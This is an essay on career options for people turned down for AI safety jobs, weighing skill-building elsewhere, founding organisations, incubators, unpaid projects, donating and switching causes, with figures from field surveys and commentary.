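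Short timelines are the main argument against waiting. Todd thinks a person's usefulness rises with experience, while the value of each person's work falls as AI advances and more people join the field. He told 80,000 Hours that someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Students, who have the most to gain from training, should therefore plan for AI arriving somewhat later than the shortest forecasts, and established professionals should move sooner.

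If ten years of preparation would make an applicant 10 times as useful, and all that matters is how useful she is when the critical moment comes, the preparation is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the moment comes after she has finished. Two years as a software engineer will not make anyone 10 times as useful. If they double her usefulness, she needs at least a 50% chance of being ready in time. Few people can estimate the gain in usefulness or the chance of being ready well, and she can do some useful work during those years. The risk of finishing too late is therefore a weak reason, on its own, to turn down a good training job of a year or two, but a stronger reason against a six-year PhD in a subject unrelated to AI safety.

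Employers may also fail to recognise what an applicant has learned elsewhere. Thirteen experienced professionals described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey said they would accept outside experience, but interviewers may care more about familiarity with the field. Organisations can typically hire outsiders for finance and legal work, according to Zurek, but they usually want programme managers who already know AI safety. Anyone who leaves to build skills should stay in touch with people in the field and publish some relevant work. Otherwise, she may have nobody to vouch for her when she reapplies, even if she is a stronger candidate.

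Engineering jobs at AI companies are an especially attractive way to build skills because they could lead to safety work later. These companies often have their engineers turn safety research into products. But 80,000 Hours thinks that most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous AI, leaving less time to prepare. It also warns that new employees may absorb their colleagues' views, that high pay makes it hard to leave, and that governments and independent testers may distrust people who own shares in a company they would be judging.

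One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted thought one more machine learning researcher would do trivial harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so she would add about one part in 6,000 to the field's effort, and what she learned could help safety much more. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in this argument but distrusts it because people can use it to justify almost anything. An applicant can often avoid the dilemma by working for a large technology company or one that builds applications on existing AI models. She would learn many of the same engineering skills there, though less about the most advanced systems.

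### What automation does to both plans

Employers may soon need fewer people for many of the jobs that people are now training for. In interviews in late 2025, employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. Someone who starts a two-year training plan now will finish within that period.

Progress since then makes the forecast look reasonable, or even slow. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026, AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers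 chose which tasks to give the agents, so the 46% isn't the share of a junior researcher's job that AI can do. The tasks were also much shorter than a whole project, but much of a beginner's work in her first months consists of tasks about that long.

People still have to check the results. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. The employers MATS interviewed said experienced engineers are better at checking because they notice when an agent's code is badly designed. Juniors often accept such code, and someone has to rewrite it later.

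This is a reason to apply for junior jobs now, while employers still offer them. It also affects which skills are worth learning outside the field. Two years of routine programming may be of little use by 2028, but experience of managing people or working in government should stay useful for longer. Most of the technical organisations in the MATS interviews expected Connectors, the people who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years. An applicant rejected in 2024 for having more theories than experiments may therefore find more demand for her ideas, if she can now use agents to test them.

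Researchers usually learn to judge experiments by running many of them, but agents are taking over that work. Moving to industry doesn't avoid this problem, since Todd expects that ordinary companies will also employ fewer junior office workers and somewhat more managers.

He also points out that partial automation often creates jobs. Analysing images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and employment of radiologists has risen even though AI does that part well. Something similar could happen in AI safety, where there are plenty of experiments to run. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, told him that it had about 30 excellent projects and enough staff for one or two of them in the next quarter. If agents reduce the staff time each project takes, METR could start more projects and need more people to direct them, but it would want people who can tell when an agent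 has gone wrong. An applicant could learn more about that in a job, in AI safety or elsewhere, where a senior engineer reviews how she directs and corrects agents than in a better-paid job without that review.

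## Is it better to start an organisation, donate, or work on another problem?

Both applying again and training elsewhere depend on an AI safety employer eventually hiring the applicant. She could instead start an organisation, work unpaid, donate or move to a different problem. A new organisation would also create jobs for other applicants, but most people who can't get a junior job are badly placed to start one.

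### The case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued for more AI safety organisations in September 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research. His first argument was that employers were turning away capable people. Apollo's hiring round was still open, and he thought its applicants could staff a handful of new groups. He said he had no solid method for estimating the surplus, but guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the high one included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

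Hobbhahn then supposed that alignment might be as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000. Only 100 to 500 people were working on alignment, so the field would have to grow tenfold every two years or so to close the gap by about 2033. He thought existing organisations might manage tenfold growth in four years, but not in two, so new ones would have to employ the other people needed. He thought little would be lost if more than half of the new organisations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work.

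The field has grown more slowly than even his slower scenario, tenfold growth every four years. At that rate it would have grown more than fivefold between 2022 and 2025, but by the headcounts given earlier, it grew less than threefold. However, the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how many researchers a problem needs, since most of its workers built and ran factories.

One commenter doubted that new organisations were the best way to grow. Large and small companies tend to grow by similar percentages, so the large ones add most of the jobs. At 20% a year, a group of 100 adds 20 people and a group of five adds one.

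*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the source of those headcounts, gives more support to Hobbhahn's view. It lists 15 technical groups that began in 2024 and had an estimated 83 staff in total by September 2025. Technical work was gaining about 100 people a year, so these groups made up a large share of the growth, although some of their staff probably came from other safety organisations. More than half of the 83 worked at Goodfire or Transluce, and most of the other groups had five people or fewer.

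Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, replied to Hobbhahn that the funder wanted to spend more and might well fund some new organisations. But she warned that people who started one might not find it easy to raise money. She had no team yet, and seed grants to young, inexperienced founders had often led to complications that academic grants did not, so Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to do a PhD or change career. A manager at the LTFF similarly expected to prioritise independent researchers over most new organisations, even if his fund raised twice as much.

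Money is easier to find now, and Coefficient Giving's staff look for founders for projects they have designed, so an experienced person has a better chance than in 2023. Recent graduates may benefit less, because their inexperience is still a concern.

### Does AI safety undervalue founders?

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, argued that the field needed more founders because one founder can create places for many researchers. Mentor applications to MATS were growing by 50% a year and trainee applications even faster, but the number of researchers in the field was growing by only 25%. At that rate the field would grow sixfold in eight years, well short of the 10- to 100-fold growth Kidd had in mind.

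Kidd blamed the shortage partly on temperament. The people most worried about an AI catastrophe tend to be cautious and theoretical, while founders have to take risks. Researchers also get more status, and often better pay and easier access to advisers. He acknowledged that, as a founder, he had a stake in the matter, and that he had less evidence than he would have liked.

In response to fears that fast growth would lower the field's quality, Kidd argued that funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high, and that a larger field would achieve more even if the average researcher were weaker. He also disputed the view that great founders succeed without help. He noted that Y Combinator has helped to produce some very successful startups, and that he would probably have struggled to expand MATS without the contacts he made at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22.

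A LessWrong commenter with long experience of judging grants suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders are the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, companies the commenter considered centrally responsible for the danger. The commenter thought the best safety organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problem while running them. That understanding matters more for a safety nonprofit than for an ordinary startup, because a startup with a useless product loses its customers, while a nonprofit can keep raising money for a research plan that will never work.

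The critic also doubted that high standards would protect the field, because people who want its money learn to imitate what selectors look for. The critic thought that encouraging young people to start something in "AI safety" would, by default, produce companies that sell training environments to the big AI developers.

Kidd replied with a list of founders he admired, including those of Redwood Research, METR and Apollo. He knew of only two companies of the kind the critic described, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The critic answered that the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear. Counting organisations doesn't settle the dispute, since one company the size of Anthropic could do more good or harm than all 150.

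The critic wants many more people to start organisations, and Kidd wants founders to publish their plans for criticism, so they disagree less than their argument suggests. An applicant can write and publish a plan in a week or two. If she can't explain what her organisation would do and why existing ones aren't doing it, she has found out early that she isn't ready.

### Who is likely to succeed as a founder?

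MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organisations. That share is high, but it is a poor guide for someone MATS rejected, because the programme is selective and its alumni leave with contacts and a mentor who knows their work. It accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% three years later. The 10% figure also presumably counts three co-founders of one group as three founders, and it doesn't show how many of the groups still exist.

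In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She guessed that at most a few dozen organisations start each year, fewer survive, and perhaps a handful make a real difference. There might be plenty of potential founders but too little support for them.

Being rejected for jobs doesn't rule someone out as a founder. Hobbhahn failed to get the jobs he applied for in 2022. One commenter on his post had led a machine learning team and spent about 18 months on independent alignment research, but many employers had rejected them too. The commenter had enough ideas to occupy a handful of staff and was a plausible founder, though the comment led to a job instead. Founding is a less plausible option for a graduate who keeps failing work tests. Founders have no supervisor, and employers reject many juniors because nobody has time to supervise them.

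New groups may also compete for the same senior people. Hobbhahn answered that many good mentors work at large AI companies where they have few newcomers to mentor, and that fairly junior people can learn to mentor by doing it. But if a researcher who supervises four people leaves to start a group and supervises four there, she creates no new places until her old employer replaces her. The gain is clearer when the founder previously worked alone or comes from outside the field.

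Every new group also needs someone to handle contracts, payroll and hiring. By 2023, Hobbhahn had stopped worrying about finding such people, as he saw many good ones looking for work. But Zurek's sources in 2026 described senior operations staff as particularly scarce. A small group can avoid some of the operations work by finding a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that hosts it and manages its money.

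### Incubators and failure rates

Incubators offer founders some of what they lack. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* describes a London programme in which participants try out possible co-founders, get advice from experienced entrepreneurs, meet donors and investors, and can ask for a stipend. Eleven organisations took part in the winter 2024–25 pilot, and Catalyze Impact reported that "a number" of them had received initial funding. Catalyze Impact also runs a funding circle for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year.

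However, an incubator is not an easy way around the job market. Zurek points out that applicants usually need credibility to get in, and that this credibility usually comes from the kinds of research jobs and fellowships that rejected them.

Results from incubators are hard to find. Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, a proposal for a London pilot, set a target for at least 30% of its organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Published accounts of other incubators describe more modest outcomes. According to Snodin's *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, a team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities spent a year collecting ideas for AI projects, turning the best into proposals and looking for founders. It ended up running one project itself and hoping to launch another.

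An incubator for longtermist projects, including AI safety, that Open Philanthropy funded in 2020 and 2021 reported that more than 250 people answered its surveys, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermist work and entrepreneurship. It ran a ten-week fellowship for ten people, which cost about $80,000. Five of their seven projects applied for funding and three received offers, but only one founder took the money and continued the project. The organisers also tried to match 15 ideas with founders, but only one idea reached the stage where its adviser assessed candidates. The incubator closed after about a year, mainly because its three leaders moved on or didn't want to continue alone.

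Published lists of organisations make a new one's prospects look much better. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 39 technical groups that began between 2022 and 2024, of which only one, a university group, had closed. The list came from web searches in 2025, so it probably omits groups that had already disappeared. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 31 new organisations and 8 closures or changes of direction between 2024 and mid-2026. But 24 of the new organisations date from 2024, 7 from 2025 and none from the first half of 2026, so its records are clearly incomplete.

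A contractor who tried to map the whole field for MATS in spring 2026 found some of the short-lived projects that such lists miss. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes countless websites that someone had built in a burst of enthusiasm, with a statement of the problem and a contact address, and then abandoned.

### Unpaid projects

An applicant can also start something much smaller. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a November 2025 post based on a conversation between forum users Pauliina and plex, urges people to stop applying and do useful work unpaid if they expect powerful AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves and have a sufficient financial safety net.

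The writer had spent about seven months mainly on applications. The post recommends choosing a risk and one to three promising ways to reduce it, finding the people already working on them, and offering those people specific help. This can work. For example, plex once handed an organisation that runs AI safety websites to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while.

It is often worth spending time on a project or volunteer work instead of job applications. In the time that 20 applications took, the 2019 applicant could have done more than half of a three-month project of the kind Hobbhahn recommends. Volunteers also gain a colleague who can vouch for them.

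The fourth condition excludes many people. One commenter advised having enough savings to last at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond the end of the planned project, and didn't recommend unpaid work as a first job. Others pointed out that some people have children or student loans. Someone in that position could work on a project for four to eight hours a week alongside a paid job. Another commenter warned that lobbying is hard to start without contacts or credentials, and that people who don't know what they are doing can cause harm.

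Several commenters disagreed about whether any of this addresses the underlying shortage. One wrote that the field doesn't have enough money to keep lots of senior jobs open for people who gain the right skills. Others thought money was now plentiful and mentors were scarce. On either view, a volunteer who hopes for a salary still needs a vacancy, and if every rejected applicant volunteered, organisations would have to choose among them and find time to check their work. Volunteering makes more sense when the work would be useful even if it didn't lead to a job, such as correcting errors on an important organisation's website.

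### Donating

Someone who earns to give doesn't need an AI safety organisation to hire her, but the impact of her donations depends on what larger donors leave unfunded. They left a good deal unfunded in 2023, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving expected its main donor alone to fund $1 billion in AI grants, which is 50,000 times a $20,000 donation.

The small gift is still worth something despite that comparison. Suppose funders pay for the best projects first. If new money lets them reach projects that do half as much good per dollar, an extra dollar in the same pool also does half as much good as before. A gift to an ordinary research group is therefore probably worth more now than it will be once Anthropic's staff can donate most of their shares.

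But because there are so few grantmakers, they will overlook some good projects, and there are others they can't fund. A donor may know a capable researcher who needs three months' rent, or may want to pay for political campaigns that Good Ventures can't finance. She can do more good by funding projects like these than by adding to a large fund's budget.

Her gift may even achieve more than taking a popular junior job would. Suppose a year of junior research is worth $200,000 to the field, and she would do it 5% better than the runner-up, who would leave the field if not hired. Taking the job then adds $10,000 a year, while a software engineer who earns the Bay Area median given earlier and gives away 10% donates $22,200. If she would do the job 20% better, taking it adds $40,000, which is more than the donation, and may also lead to senior work. The donation looks better mainly for someone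 who expects to be one of many similar candidates.

A much larger estimate instead favours working on AI safety over donating. A student on the EA Forum wondered whether a dentist who gave away $80,000 a year might do more good than an average AI safety worker. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) supported the view that the safety worker does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to charities as effective as the ones GiveWell recommends, which mostly work in global health. A reader then found that Hazem had attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose real estimate was 25%, and had cited another forecast that didn't exist. Hazem warned that other numbers might be wrong too.

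Correcting the 0.75% would raise the estimate. But that estimate compares AI safety with global health, and if preventing an AI catastrophe is worth so much, donations to AI safety are also worth more. The dentist could keep her job and donate to AI safety instead.

Some commenters on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* suggested that an applicant with good judgement should save her money and fund her own work. Another said he would rather fund someone else's safety work now than his own years later, particularly if a grantmaker had already approved the other person. The second view is more persuasive for an applicant with a long run of rejections, unless she has a finished project that suggests the employers were wrong.

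### Changing cause

Benjamin Todd's suggestions for people without offers include working on a different cause for a year or two. Some of those causes have impressive records. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives the example of diarrhoea, which kills 3 million fewer people a year than it did five decades ago, thanks to work such as the development of oral rehydration therapy.

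Jobs on other problems are not necessarily easier to get. Ball and the 2019 applicant both looked well beyond AI. Animal charities struggle mainly to fill jobs that need scarce skills, so moving there helps most if the applicant has one of those skills. Global health has many employers outside EA, including governments and aid agencies. Comparable figures for biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous pandemics, are missing.

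Some other causes have a more established route for would-be founders. Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, reports that it has incubated more than 50 charities since 2018 and that they have raised over $68 million. It gave them $3.6 million in seed grants, roughly $70,000 each. Its leaders have repeatedly turned down money to do the same for AI, which none of the staff ranked as their top cause. When the organisation set up a programme for companies, the forum post *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator instead* called for a public discussion of why AI safety incubators had achieved so little.

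People who think AI is by far the largest risk reply that even a small chance of helping is worth more than a good career elsewhere. One model assumes that 100,000 safety workers would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. By its estimate, one more safety career would cut the risk by 49 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that career would save about 390,000 lives on average, and an applicant with a 1% chance of having one would save 3,900 on average.

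Average figures overstate how much good a borderline candidate would do. In another version of the model, a tenth of the workers do 90% of the good, so each of the others does only a ninth as much as the average worker. Her 3,900 lives would then become about 430, which is still a lot. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* suggests a limit to this kind of reasoning. Fewer than 10 billion people share whatever influence the present generation has over the future, so someone whose chance of making the difference is much worse than one in 10 billion can probably find a better use for her share. On the numbers above, the borderline applicant's chance is about one in 18 million, well within that limit.

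The weak point is the figure of 20 percentage points, which is a guess. High stakes are a reason to keep applying, but also to donate to AI safety or work on other risks to humanity. If an applicant thinks a biosecurity job would do a tenth as much good as one in AI safety, but that she is ten times as likely to get it, the two searches are equally worthwhile. She can apply for both kinds of job until one requires years of specialised training.
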